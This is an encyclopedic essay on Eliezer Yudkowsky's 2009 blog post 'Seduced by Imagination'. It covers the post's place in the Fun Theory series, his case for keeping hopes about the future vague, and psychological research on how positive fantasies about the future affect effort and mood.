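# "Seduced by Imagination": Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning against vivid daydreams of utopia

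## The post and its place in the Fun Theory series

"Seduced by Imagination" is a short blog post that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, published on 16 January 2009. He advises people who hope for a much better future to keep the hope vague, because imagining a wonderful world in detail can drain the energy they need for their present lives. The post belongs to a series on Fun Theory, Yudkowsky's name for the study of what would make a very long life in a very good future worth living. Its warning is unusual in the series, most of which helps readers think about good futures in more detail.

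### Yudkowsky, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

At the time, Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit concerned with advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he had tried to do AI safety research directly but made less progress than he wanted. He turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the research required, and hoped to return to it once enough other people had them.

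He did this teaching on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006. The blog's *About* page gives its general theme as "how to move our beliefs closer to reality" in spite of overconfidence and wishful thinking. A few dozen people wrote for it, and PeerInfinity's wiki entry *Overcoming Bias* lists Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, as the two primary contributors. In October 2008 a blogger called nameandnature (2008) introduced it to friends as the blog of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which researches humanity's long-term prospects, and described the blog's purpose as self-help and social change.

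By his own account, Yudkowsky posted there daily from August 2007 to May 2009 because he thought a daily deadline would make him write faster. "Seduced by Imagination" reflects that routine. He starts from the argument of the previous day's post, and he defines a phrase because a reader had asked what it meant.

The post soon moved from Overcoming Bias to a new site, LessWrong. On 27 January, eleven days after the post appeared, Yudkowsky told readers about plans for a more open sister site where they could write their own posts and vote on other people's. A test version went live with "no old posts imported as yet", according to a notice preserved in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. Yudkowsky then moved his old posts to LessWrong to give it some initial content, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog. People now read "Seduced by Imagination" on LessWrong, with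 the original and later comments underneath.

In *Original Sequences*, Bensinger lists "Seduced by Imagination" 24th of the 26 posts in the Fun Theory series. He orders the posts by topic, not date, and five of them came out after this one.

### A heaven that would attract nobody

In January 2002, Yudkowsky posted *Singularity Fun Theory*, a page of questions such as whether eternal life will be boring and whether each small gain in fun takes a far larger gain in intelligence. The Fun Theory series of December 2008 and January 2009 replaced that page.

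The problem that opens the series predates it. George Orwell, writing as John Freeman in the weekly *Tribune* on 20 December 1943, thought Charles Dickens was almost the only modern writer who could depict happiness convincingly. His standard example of failure was the Christian heaven. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* wiki page reproduces a passage in which he calls it a commonplace that heaven "as usually portrayed, would attract nobody". Christian writers, he wrote, either call heaven indescribable or offer gold, precious stones and endless hymns. He thought secular utopias did no better. He found the noble horses in *Gulliver's Travels* dreary and doubted that anyone wanted to live in H. G. Wells's hygienic garden suburbs.

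Yudkowsky knew the essay as Orwell's "Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun" and returned to it repeatedly. He also found his own example, a sermon by Reverend Doctor George Hawes. Hawes's heaven is a city 15,000 miles square, with diamond buildings, golden streets, room for a hundred billion souls and no policemen, but it gives its residents no purpose.

Yudkowsky calls what these writers fail to describe "eutopia", a future that really is good to live in. He uses "utopia" for the tidy, perfect society that a reader would be glad to leave. In much of the series, he explains how attempts at eutopia end up as utopia. On 26 January he condensed these explanations into *31 Laws of Fun*, a list of advice for authors and futurists.

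One of Yudkowsky's answers is that utopian writers describe the moment of arrival. An exhausted peasant who hears that he will never have to work again, and that the streets are gold, has heard very good news. Two months later, he is used to the gold and has nothing to do. So Yudkowsky tells authors to imagine an ordinary day for someone who has lived there for a while.

Yudkowsky also thinks most utopias go wrong about work, because they abolish effort altogether. Making a video game easier does not always make it better, and he thinks the same is true of a life. In his view, a good future would remove drudgery to make room for better challenges. For much the same reason, he distrusts futures full of buttons that do wonderful things for people. Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and played their own music, and he wants the inhabitants of eutopia to do interesting things with their own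 minds and bodies, or at least with tools they understand, and to grow stronger over time.

### What the series was for

In "The Uses of Fun (Theory)", posted on 2 January 2009, two weeks before "Seduced by Imagination", Yudkowsky gave three reasons for studying Fun Theory.

The first was motivation. If every imagined future looks like a terrible place to live, people will not work to bring one about and will see little point in living to reach it. Yudkowsky was arguing particularly against Leon Kass and other members of President Bush's Council on Bioethics, who said that much longer lives would be a bad thing. He thought a counterexample, a long life that sounded worth having, would do more against such an argument than a philosopher pointing out its flaw. Motivation also mattered to him for a practical reason. He favoured cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine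 can revive them, and remarked that signing up for it takes hope.

His second reason concerned religion. Believers have long tried to explain why a good God would permit so much suffering, often by pointing to the value of freedom or self-reliance. Someone can answer them by describing a world that is kinder than this one and also better for self-reliance, but not by describing a sheltered Wellsian suburb.

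The third reason came from his work on AI. He argued that once people see how many different things go into a good life, they will see how little of it would survive under a powerful AI with randomly chosen goals. Yudkowsky held that even curiosity and the pleasure of finishing a task would disappear unless somebody built the AI with great care to preserve them, whereas people tend to imagine losing only a few human peculiarities. *[SEQ RERUN] The Uses of Fun (Theory)*, from a later LessWrong project to reread the old posts in order, lists the same purposes and adds that religious heavens and failed utopias show the same human biases.

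Yudkowsky had already qualified the first of these reasons. He wrote that having nothing to look forward to was one problem, and that the opposite problem was living so completely in a fantasy of the future that a person cannot go on in the present. He recommended "thinking vaguely of the Future's hopes", thinking specifically of the horrors of the past, and spending most of one's time in the present. He had therefore given the advice of "Seduced by Imagination" by 2 January, but he had not yet described a real case of such fantasizing going wrong.

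### The world without textbooks

He supplied one ten days later, using himself as the case. In *Eutopia is Scary*, posted on 12 January, Yudkowsky argues that a better future would frighten a visitor from the present. Benjamin Franklin, brought to the early twenty-first century, would admire much of it, but other things would disgust and alarm him, and some of these would be improvements. Yudkowsky thinks utopian writers miss this because they set out to make their worlds comforting and safe. He adds that fright is no guide to what to build, since most shocking changes are bad.

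Yudkowsky had nonetheless tried imagining a better world as an exercise in fiction. He felt "an instinctive revulsion" at inventing a world that suited him perfectly, so he set out to invent one that was better than ours but in which he, a libertarian and an advocate of science, would be out of place. Whenever he thought of an arguably good idea that offended him, he put it in. People in this world do not discuss science in public, for the same reason they would not tell a friend on the way to the cinema whether the hero dies. There are no textbooks, so everyone gets to discover things afresh. This was close to sacrilege for Yudkowsky, who loved the idea of science as public knowledge, although he had already defended a version of it in an earlier post, "To Spread Science, Keep It Secret", and had taken some abuse for it.

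When Yudkowsky combined the offensive ideas, the result worked better in his imagination than any of his serious proposals, which he had designed to be sober and to alarm nobody. He started to think that abolishing textbooks might be a good idea, since all they do is take the fun out of science, and that personal competition might be a respectable motive, an idea that would once have left him "morally aghast". He also had doubts about peace and democracy. He wrote that the place was so attractive that he had to make a serious effort to keep it from sucking out his soul. In a parenthesis, he guessed that the problem was a general one and that people do better to compare their lives with the past than with a detailed better future, and said he might write a separate post about it.

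Yudkowsky was unsure how far the danger extended. He had not seen readers succumb to science fiction's famous good futures, such as Iain Banks's Culture, and he suspected that the danger arises mainly when a world fits one person too well. He had published only glimpses of the setting and was still wondering whether he dared publish more. When a reader promised that everyone would be fine, he replied that most would, but that he had to ask whether it would drive more than five per cent of his audience insane.

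It is hard to tell how much of this is a joke. The evidence is one author's report about one invented world, and he admitted that he could not repeat the effect. But the case is more interesting than a simple daydream because he grew attached to the world even though, as a precaution, he had designed it not to suit his tastes.

### The warning, and the series around it

"Seduced by Imagination" came four days later as a separate post. Yudkowsky begins by defending vague hopes, since people know little about the future and may enjoy it more if it surprises them. He then gives what he calls a more severe warning, "It's not a good idea to dwell much on imagined pleasant futures", because nobody can actually dwell in them. Having explained why most utopias are dreary, he tells readers not to use the explanation to invent an extremely seductive one and set stories there. He describes the pull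 of such a world as an almost physical sensation, something out of H. P. Lovecraft, and then analyzes its components. He admits that people need hope most when they have just suffered a blow, but that is also when an imaginary world is most tempting. They need enough Fun Theory to justify their hope, but not so much detail that it replaces the work of making the future good. He does not know how much detail is too much. He ends by asking whether the abstract theory, together with an understanding of what was wrong with the old utopias, is already enough to make readers look forward to tomorrow and feel that the future would be worth staying alive to see.

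This is hard to reconcile with "Visualizing Eutopia", posted a month earlier on 16 December 2008, in which Yudkowsky complained that people do not imagine good futures in enough detail. He had asked Hanson what he would do with unlimited power. Hanson said he would be very careful and ask for advice, and when Yudkowsky asked what advice he would give himself, Hanson preferred to wait until the situation arose. Yudkowsky thought this was evading the question, and admitted he had done the same for years by planning to build a superintelligent AI and let it work out what a good future was. He came to find it suspicious that he had a procedure for getting the answer but no idea how to begin answering the question himself. He compared this to designing an arithmetic chip by abstract reasoning without ever trying a sum, which is possible but strange. He also thought that people who have never pictured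 anything they want will not feel, at gut level, why a good future is worth the trouble. Hanson replied in the comments that he did not consider any scenario unworthy of thought, only that some were more important than others.

*31 Laws of Fun*, published ten days after "Seduced by Imagination", tells people who want to write eutopian stories to read at least three books on how to write and to practise on easier settings first. At the end, Yudkowsky adds that imagining worlds much better than one's own "may suck out your soul like an emotional vacuum cleaner", and refers the reader to the earlier post.

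MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Seduced by Imagination*, quotes the LessWrong wiki's summary, which says the post "is not about Fun Theory proper" but contains an important warning about how not to use it. This seems right as far as it goes. Fun Theory is about which futures would be good, while the warning is about what happens to a person who spends too long imagining one. A future could be good even if dwelling on it now does harm. A month earlier, Yudkowsky had wanted Hanson to work out an answer and report back, which is different from dwelling on an imagined future.

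Yudkowsky's own experience suggests that this distinction is less secure than it sounds. He began imagining the world without textbooks as an exercise, with a safeguard, and still had to pull himself away from it. Yet in *31 Laws of Fun* he recommends much the same exercise to others, and tells them they will know they are doing it right if their ideals change. A writer who follows this advice has no obvious way to tell when it has stopped being just an exercise.

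The warning also belongs partly to Fun Theory itself, because motivation was the first of the theory's three uses. If the theory has to make people want the future, it also has to address how much of that future they should picture, and the question at the end of the post was a genuine one. Readers who took it up in the comments disagreed. One answered yes, saying that Yudkowsky and a few others had convinced him and that he now looked forward to the future without reservation. Another found the series too abstract to stir any feeling, and thought that some people, even clever ones, would respond better to something cruder and more concrete, like a monkey with a million bananas. A third thought the public would need to hear about their health, their marriages and a grandfather's dementia before they cared, even if the few people who would build the AI might not.

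## Why hopes for the future should be vague

Yudkowsky left open how much of a good future people should picture, but he gave two reasons for keeping their hopes vague, one about what people can know and the other about what they enjoy.

### Weak information

The argument about knowledge is that people have little reliable information about the future, much less than about the past, and that a rational belief should be no more detailed than the information behind it. A rational view of the future, or a rational hope for it, therefore contains little detail.

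Yudkowsky expected his readers to dislike the word "vague". People who are trying to reason better use it as an insult, usually for a claim that can't be proved wrong. His examples include a herbal remedy with benefits too hazy to check and a prophecy worded so that no event could count against it. The seller of the remedy is confident that it works and vague only about what would show that it doesn't, whereas a person with a vague hope admits to being unsure of the details. Someone who expects the next fifty years to bring good things, without knowing which, will be proved wrong if those years are mostly miserable. Yudkowsky also wants the expectation to be justified, ideally because the person has often, if irregularly, been pleasantly surprised before. He considers this the opposite of having vague reasons to believe in one specific happy outcome.

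Each detail added to a picture of the future makes the whole picture less likely to be right, even though it makes the picture feel more real. Suppose someone imagines life in 2100 with ten details, such as a cure for dementia and a two-day working week. If each detail has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8^10, or about 11%. With five details, it would be about 33%.

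Yudkowsky had described this effect in 2007, in *Burdensome Details*. In a 1981 experiment, 68% of the subjects thought it more likely that President Reagan would support unwed mothers and cut support to local governments than that he would support unwed mothers. The first prediction cannot be more likely, because the second comes true whenever the first does. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Professional forecasters also made it in 1982, when one group gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations than another group gave to a break for any reason. Yudkowsky advises asking how anyone could know each detail. If a futurist describes a war that starts when China rejects an arms agreement, Yudkowsky wants to know why it has to be China.

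Some psychologists think these subjects were more sensible than they seem. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (Maguire et al., 2018) distinguishes rolls of a die, which teach an observer nothing about the next roll, from events that people can learn from. This dispute is about how people judge probabilities and does not affect the 11%.

The 11% assumes that the details are independent, and in a real future they usually wouldn't be. A society that can cure dementia can probably cure many other diseases. If the first detail is 80% likely, and each later one is 95% likely once the earlier ones have come true, the whole picture has about an even chance. Yudkowsky later warned against forgetting this on Arbital, an explanatory website he wrote for, and called the error the multiple-stage fallacy. A person who divides an event into enough stages, and refuses to be very confident about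 any of them, can make almost anything look improbable. One of his examples was Donald Trump's nomination in 2016. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) quotes his guess that the statistician Nate Silver had judged the later stages without imagining how his view of Trump would change once Trump had got through the earlier ones.

A picture can also be wrong in some details and still be mostly right. Even if the ten details are independent, the chance that at least eight come true is about 68%. The arithmetic is therefore a good reason not to count on the complete picture, but not a reason to doubt that the future will be good. A good future could come about in many ways, and a vague hope covers all of them.

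### Predicting how it would feel

Anyone who imagines a good future is also predicting how it would feel to live there, and people make such predictions badly. Gilbert and Wilson (2009) argue in *Why the brain talks to itself* that the brain simulates an event, and the person uses the feeling this produces to predict how the real event will feel. The prediction goes wrong when the simulation differs from the event.

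Robin Hanson had quoted an earlier article by the same two psychologists in *Your Future Has Detail*, a post on Overcoming Bias. People who imagine missing a train tend to remember the worst time they missed one. People who imagine winning the lottery are more likely to think of the first day than of the 297th, when much of the excitement would have gone. Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about utopias that describe only the moment of arrival. In *Affective forecasting*, Wilson and Gilbert (2005) use the term "impact bias" for the general tendency to overestimate how strong future feelings will be and how long they will last. They attribute it partly to people focusing on the event and forgetting everything else that will be on their minds.

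A comment under Hanson's post describes an online chat in which someone told Yudkowsky that they wanted to spend a million years having sex with catgirls. Yudkowsky predicted that they would be bored after two weeks. Two years later, the person had lost the desire even though they had never met any catgirls.

A sparse picture of the future can mislead as badly as a rich one, though, if the person trusts the feeling it gives them. In one study, people heard about an interesting lecture in an inconvenient place and a boring one in a convenient place. Those who thought the lectures were a year away predicted that they would go to the interesting one, while those who thought the lectures were the next day chose the convenient one. The first group had left the journey out of what they imagined. Hanson similarly thought that when intellectuals consider the distant future, they concentrate on a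 few abstract moral or aesthetic considerations and forget the many details that will make people's lives slightly better or worse.

Lectures and lottery wins are also very different from life in a world centuries away, where nobody can compare predicted feelings with actual ones. Wilson and Gilbert add that people are especially bad at predicting how quickly they will recover from negative events, which matters less for judging a hope. In a small virtual-reality experiment, *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases*, participants predicted stronger feelings, both pleasant and unpleasant, than they had when they entered the scenes, but the results only partly supported Gilbert and Wilson's explanation.

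### Two worlds with the same good news

Yudkowsky made the argument about enjoyment in "Justified Expectation of Pleasant Surprises", which he posted on 15 January, the day before "Seduced by Imagination". He had been trying a computer game whose status screen showed from the start every ability his character could buy later, dark and inactive but fully described. He thought this was a mistake, though he admitted he was not a game designer. He got all the good news at once, then had a long wait in which to compare his weak character with what it might become.

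Yudkowsky compares hearing about a gift in advance with receiving it as a surprise. Advance news is pleasant, but the person still has to wait for the gift. A surprise brings the news and the gift together, and he expects this to have the larger effect at that moment. He concludes that the same gifts would give more pleasure if nobody announced them, though he says he could not think of a good experiment to back this up.

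Yudkowsky then asks readers to imagine two worlds. In both, life is full of challenge and novelty, and people become cleverer and gain new abilities as they age. In the first, everybody talks openly about the abilities to come. In the second, older people refuse to discuss certain aspects of growing up, and the young have to wait and see. He asks which world readers would prefer and how strongly they would want to go on living in each. The second seemed more alive to him: "I've got to stay alive to find out what happens next, right?"

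Yudkowsky thought that to stay interested in life, people need to expect good things without knowing what they are. He had met people who seemed to have been run over by life although no great catastrophe had happened to them, and he thought going without hope for a long time was enough to cause this.

Many commenters preferred the first world, and some of them designed games. One developer's rule of thumb was never to make players choose without information, because they end up wishing they had bought something else. Another critic described a player who reaches level 10 and learns that flying required two points in agility by level 6. He compared this to a college that hides its graduation requirements. A third thought that secrecy would worsen the problem Yudkowsky was complaining about, because players who know only that they missed something can regret everything, including abilities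 they could never have had, rather than just the things they missed.

Others said that planning was much of the fun. Fans of the game *Diablo II* had put its entire list of skills online, with the effect of each point spent, and some players liked to choose a spectacular spell and plan how to reach it. Yudkowsky also had some support from a commenter who had given up *World of Warcraft* for a time because looking forward to later pleasures spoiled the current ones.

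The objection about control also applies beyond games. One commenter felt that if they did not know their future, somebody else was in control of their life, or nobody was. Another wanted to hear about sexually transmitted diseases before going on a first date. A third doubted that anyone could justifiably expect a secret to be pleasant, since people share good news more readily than bad.

Yudkowsky replied that this was "poor game design compensating for poor game design". He argued that players need to see far ahead when a game has irreversible choices and only one way through. A game with several routes to the same end, more like real life, could surprise them without spoiling their plans. One critic answered that all but the best designers make mistakes, and that information lets players work around those mistakes. Another suggested letting players undo their choices easily, so that they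 could both discover and plan.

Real life does offer several ways to reach most goals, but it also includes choices that nobody can undo, such as whether to have a child, and the commenters have the better case about those. This is hard to see in the thought experiment because Yudkowsky stipulates that the two worlds are equally rich. Outside it, people use information to change what happens to them, so the first world would have more good events.

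### Surprise and anticipation

There was already some evidence for Yudkowsky's guess about surprise. In *The pleasures of uncertainty* (2005), Wilson and colleagues gave people an unexpected dollar coin attached to a card. Their good mood lasted longer when the text on the card was hard to make sense of. But these people were uncertain only about why they had received the coin, whereas the young in Yudkowsky's second world do not know what they will receive. *The Pleasure Paradox of Big Buffs* (Psychology of Games, 2018) applies the idea to video games, suggesting, for example, that designers wait until the next day to tell players how they earned a reward. The writer concedes that most designers would consider this bad practice, and hopes that someone will test it.

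Uncertainty can also make things worse. In *The feeling of uncertainty intensifies affective reactions*, Bar-Anan, Wilson and Gilbert (2009) had people watch film clips and repeat phrases that suggested certainty or uncertainty. Everyone got the same information about the clips. Feeling uncertain made pleasant clips more pleasant and unpleasant clips more unpleasant. A vague future may therefore please people who expect it to go well but distress those who don't.

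*Balancing Prediction and Surprise* describes a study in which students' feelings about their marks depended more on how the marks compared with their expectations than on the marks themselves, and bad surprises affected them more than good ones. This is another reason to avoid very specific hopes, because a good outcome of a different kind could still disappoint. But it is equally a reason to avoid hope altogether, which Yudkowsky certainly does not want.

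Whether people say they want good news early depends on the news. For *Cassandra's Regret* (2017), Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero had 1,016 adults interviewed in Germany and 1,002 in Spain. In Germany, 59.6% did not want to know their Christmas presents in advance, 6.8% did, and the rest were unsure. Of those asked to imagine watching a recorded football match, 76.9% did not want a friend to tell them the result. People split almost evenly on learning the sex of an unborn child, which parents can use to plan, with 40.3% against knowing and 43.4% for. Wanting a surprise about one of these things only weakly predicted wanting one about another. The researchers deliberately picked questions likely to make people prefer ignorance, and they measured what people said they wanted, which may differ from what people would enjoy.

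When LessWrong readers reread the post some years later, one asked whether research hadn't shown that people get more enjoyment from planning holidays in advance. The evidence for this is weaker than its reputation suggests. Dutch researchers followed 1,530 people through 2006, of whom 974 took a summer holiday. They scored happiness by subtracting how gloomy and unhappy people had felt from how much they had enjoyed their daily tasks. According to the World Database of Happiness, the future holidaymakers averaged 2.25 in March, months before anyone left, and the others 2.07. In November the averages were 2.19 and 2.06, no longer a significant difference. The researchers suggested that the holidaymakers had been happier beforehand because they were looking forward to the trip. However, the gap had shrunk only from 0.18 to 0.13, and happier people may take more holidays. A Japanese study,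 *What Promotes the Happiness of Vacationers*, makes this second explanation more likely. Travellers scored higher than non-travellers both before and after the winter break, by 89.0 to 82.4 at first and 86.4 to 81.2 at the end.

The experiment in *Savoring Interventions Increase Positive Emotions After a Social-Evaluative Hassle* avoids this problem by assigning people at random. One group spent 15 minutes planning a dream holiday, imagining what they would see, hear, smell and taste. Exercises of this kind increased positive emotions after a stressful social task. The effect was on mood shortly afterwards, and the experiment did not compare a detailed daydream with a vague one, but detailed imagining still seems to have done people some good.

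Neither of Yudkowsky's arguments for vagueness shows that imagining the future in detail does harm. A person can picture a future in great detail while knowing that it will probably never happen, as novelists do. Imagining a future also doesn't spoil it the way a walkthrough spoils a game, because a walkthrough is accurate. If people know as little about the future as Yudkowsky thinks, most of what they imagine will be wrong, and the real future will still surprise them.

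## How an imagined future can drain the present

Yudkowsky's main claim in "Seduced by Imagination" is that dwelling on a detailed good future is harmful. He calls the harm "soul-sucking", meaning that the imagined future draws interest and energy away from present life, and he lists its symptoms.

### The symptoms

The dreamer thinks about the imagined world more and more often. Real problems come to seem less interesting, so the dreamer thinks about them less. Real life also becomes less enjoyable by comparison. Someone who has spent the evening imagining a world without illness or tedious work will find the next morning's commute more annoying and breakfast less of a pleasure, which gives them another reason to return to the daydream.

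Yudkowsky thinks people should compare their lives with Earth's past rather than an imagined future, because the past shows them how far things have come. One commenter already did this. He was glad not to be a subsistence farmer who might starve after a bad harvest, and could not imagine being miserable because he did not live in a perfectly governed future, though he admitted to envying celebrities. But the advice assumes that people see the past accurately. Another commenter pointed out that H. P. Lovecraft, whose horror stories Yudkowsky had compared the feeling to, wrote about a man seduced by memories of an idealized past.

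Yudkowsky also warns that the dreamer may fall into an affective death spiral, a term he introduced in 2007 for a feedback loop in which liking an idea makes a person believe more good things about it, which makes them like it more. Eventually they look for new things to apply the idea to because doing so feels good. He compared the process to a chamber full of mousetraps loaded with ping-pong balls, where each trap that goes off sets off others. A dreamer in this spiral keeps finding more nice things to say about the imagined future and becomes reluctant to admit that anything could go wrong there.

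Yudkowsky's earlier advice on death spirals was to split a great idea into separate claims and ask for evidence for each one, not to stop admiring things. This is harder to do with an invented world, because its inventor can remove any fault by changing the setting, while a theory about the real world can be contradicted by facts.

Finally, the dreamer starts to forget that the world is invented, that its details began as arbitrary or doubtful choices by someone with limited foresight, and that some of its clever ideas would certainly work less well in practice. The dreamer then begins to want exactly that future and to worry about not getting it.

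There is some experimental support for this last symptom. Rivadulla-Duró (2025), in *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination*, reviews studies in which imagining an event made people think it more likely. In one from 1978, voters who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the presidential election thought a Carter win more likely than did voters who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. In another, people who pictured themselves winning a contest or being arrested were more inclined to expect it to happen to them. The participants knew they had only imagined the event, but Rivadulla-Duró proposes that associative memory still handles mental images much as it handles things a person has actually seen. A dreamer could therefore know that the details were guesses and still overestimate how likely they were.

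### Who gets drawn in

The evidence in the post is Yudkowsky's own experience with the imagined world without textbooks. He suspects that an imagined world is a trap mainly for someone it fits too well, which would explain why he had not seen readers succumb to Iain Banks's Culture.

A childhood rule of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggests another explanation. Rivadulla-Duró recounts that during the Second World War, Kahneman liked to imagine winning the war single-handed, but never let himself fantasize about anything that might happen. He had noticed that such fantasies made him feel as if he already had what he wanted, so he lost the drive to make it happen. By this rule, the Culture is harmless because nobody expects to live there. A future that a reader hopes to help build would be more dangerous, whether or not it suited that reader.

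Comments from Yudkowsky's readers give mixed support to the idea that an imagined world has to fit one person to drain the present. One reader, who called the post "a real 'ouch' moment", grew up so absorbed in films, books and games that the characters felt more real than the people around them. This counts against the idea, since those works were made for large audiences. Another reader's experience fits it better. They could safely invent whole worlds, but had to stop inventing subcultures and regions unless they really meant to publish, because it was so tempting to want the world to be different in small, personal ways.

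The most serious report came from a reader of the stories Yudkowsky had set in his own invented world. They wrote that the fiction had driven them "a little insane", to the point of suicidal thoughts, and that the idea that something like it might really be happening still troubled them. They thought most readers would be fine. They seem to have suspected that the fiction was true, rather than preferred it to real life.

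Other readers felt better for thinking about good futures. One had assumed that everyone would die in some apocalypse, probably from climate change, and was much happier after reading the Fun Theory series. Another was bored after finishing an exhausting university course, and was trying out Japanese, the piano and the foundations of mathematics. The idea of building a safe and powerful AI then gave his life a focus. He wrote that it "didn't suck out my soul, but nurtured it". But he did not spend his time on specific stories about the future. Whenever he came across one, he preferred to expect some surprising better way, quite unlike the story. His motivation came from the kind of vague hope that Yudkowsky recommends.

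These comments show that Yudkowsky is not the only person to have the reaction he describes. Because they come only from people who chose to comment, we cannot use them to estimate how common either reaction is.

The psychoanalyst Robert Lindner described a much older and more extreme case in "The Jet-Propelled Couch", first published in 1954. His patient, a research physicist, believed that he spent part of his time ruling a distant interplanetary empire, and had written thousands of pages about it, with maps and a glossary. When his superiors complained about his work, he apologized and promised to spend more time on this planet. Lindner tried to treat him by entering the fantasy and looking for inconsistencies, and became absorbed in it himself. By the time he noticed, the patient had stopped believing in the empire and was only pretending for Lindner's sake. Lindner disguised the details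 and told the story for a general audience, so it is weak evidence. But if it is roughly true, a fantasy that one person builds to suit himself can also absorb someone else.

Psychologists use the term maladaptive daydreaming for spending hours a day in elaborate fantasies and finding it hard to stop. In *Trapped in a Daydream* (2018), Soffer-Dudek and Somer asked 77 people who considered themselves maladaptive daydreamers to fill in a daily questionnaire for two weeks. On days when they daydreamed more, they had more negative emotions and more obsessive-compulsive symptoms. This fits Yudkowsky's account, but unhappiness could equally have led to the daydreaming.

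Yudkowsky would expect some of that, since he thought imagined futures were most tempting just after a setback, when real life is most painful. Oettingen and Reininger (2016) describe a similar mechanism. When people have a need they cannot currently satisfy, they produce idealized fantasies of satisfying it easily. The fantasy gives them some of the enjoyment but leaves the need unmet.

### Fantasies and expectations

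Gabriele Oettingen, a psychologist at New York University and the University of Hamburg, has spent decades studying how such fantasies affect effort. Her work depends on distinguishing positive expectations, which are judgments that a desired future is likely, from positive fantasies, which are pleasant daydreams about that future, however likely the person thinks it is. A student can be fairly sure of passing an exam without ever picturing it, and another can daydream about top marks while expecting to fail.

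Oettingen and Mayer (2002), in *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, tested whether expecting a good future and fantasizing about one have opposite effects. They recruited 83 male students in Munich who were about to finish their degrees and had no job offer yet. The students rated how likely they were to find a suitable job. They also wrote down their positive and negative thoughts about starting work, and said how often they had each kind. Each student's fantasy score was the frequency of the positive thoughts minus the frequency of the negative ones.

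Two years later, the researchers reached 40 of the students. Thirteen had received no job offer, twelve had received one, and fifteen had received more. Students who had thought success likely had more offers and higher pay, while those with more positive fantasies had sent out fewer applications and had fewer offers and lower pay. Expectations and fantasies had a slight positive correlation (0.31), and their opposite effects tended to be clearer when the researchers held one constant while examining the other.

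With a sample of only forty people, a correlation of 0.31 is only just statistically significant, and the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 0.57. The fantasy score is also ambiguous, because a student could get a high one by having few negative thoughts. Perhaps worrying about unemployment made some students apply for more jobs, and pleasant daydreams had no effect on the others.

But the same pattern also appeared in students with a crush on someone, undergraduates waiting for an exam, and patients having a hip replaced. Oettingen had found it earlier in a one-year weight-loss programme, where the people who did worst combined pleasant fantasies about their weight with low expectations of losing any. In a later study, positive fantasies predicted lower grades at the end of an academic programme, even after the researchers accounted for the students' competence, expectations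 and self-discipline.

Oettingen and Mayer offer two reasons for the effect. A person who can already enjoy an imagined future has less reason to work for it, and a person who imagines everything going smoothly does not prepare for trouble. They expected the effect only where the goal is hard to reach. When someone wants a piece of cake that is within arm's length, thinking happily about it is enough to make them take it.

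All these studies followed people who already differed in how they daydreamed. In *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, Kappes and Oettingen (2011) instead assigned people to different kinds of fantasy in four experiments. They measured energy through behaviour and physical signs such as blood pressure. In the first experiment, women imagined wearing glamorous high-heeled shoes. Those who imagined this positively had less energy afterwards than those who questioned whether it would be so wonderful. Positive fantasies also left people with less energy than negative or neutral ones. Students who had imagined a marvellous week ahead felt less energetic and got less done that week.

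The fourth experiment is the most relevant to Yudkowsky's remark about people who have just suffered a blow. In it, positive fantasies about a pressing need reduced energy more than fantasies about a less pressing one. If this holds outside the laboratory, daydreaming about a better life would drain the most energy from the people with the most reason to do it.

Low energy and repeated failure might eventually make people unhappy. In *Pleasure Now, Pain Later*, Oettingen, Mayer and Portnow (2016) compared the fantasies of students and schoolchildren with their symptoms of depression. People with more positive fantasies had fewer symptoms at the time but more when measured again up to seven months later. Lower success seemed to explain part of the link between fantasies and later symptoms. The researchers did not assign people to daydream, so something else may have caused both. But the pattern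 fits the idea that daydreams comfort people at first and reduce their effort afterwards.

### How far this supports Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky says a seductive vision of the future takes energy both from present life and from the work of creating that future. This research mainly supports the second claim, with evidence he could not have got from his own experience. Most of these studies measured only effort towards the goal in the daydream. Students who daydreamed about jobs, for example, applied for fewer of them, but nobody checked whether they also took less interest in their friends or enjoyed their meals less.

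It also gives little support to the idea that keeping daydreams vague would help. The Munich study measured how pleasant and frequent the students' thoughts were, but not how detailed. Oettingen and Mayer expected the same loss of effort whether a fantasy was a well-integrated scene or only fragments of thought. On their view, a hazy, pleasant daydream about the year 2100 would be no safer than a detailed one.

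Yudkowsky's vague hope rests on past pleasant surprises, which makes it a positive expectation in Oettingen's sense rather than a hazy daydream. She and Mayer think expectations support effort because people base them on what has happened so far. Two older experiments with anagrams suggest that just asking people how well they expect to do can change the effect of imagining success. In one, people who imagined failing at the puzzles did better than people who imagined succeeding. But when the experimenters first asked everyone how well they expected to do, those who imagined success did better.

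The largest gap is between the goals in these studies and the future Yudkowsky was writing about. A student can send out another application tomorrow and see the result within months, but few people can do anything now that will noticeably change life in two hundred years. For the rest, losing the drive to work towards that future does little harm. None of these studies of fantasy followed people for more than two years, and Oettingen took part in nearly all of them.

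### Imagining the obstacle as well

Oettingen's answer to the problem is mental contrasting, a technique she developed in which a person imagines a wished-for outcome and then the obstacle in its way. Someone who wants to get fit might picture how good it would feel to run five kilometres, and then picture wanting to stay on the sofa after work. Picturing the obstacle stops them from enjoying the outcome as if they already had it, and shows them what they have to deal with.

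Oettingen, Mayer and colleagues (2005), in *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals*, found that mental contrasting ties people's commitment to their expectations of success. People who think they can overcome the obstacle commit themselves more strongly, while those who think they can't let the goal go. This helps people avoid wasting years on hopeless personal goals. But it could discourage somebody who contrasts a wonderful future for humanity with everything that stands in its way and concludes that their own efforts will make no difference.

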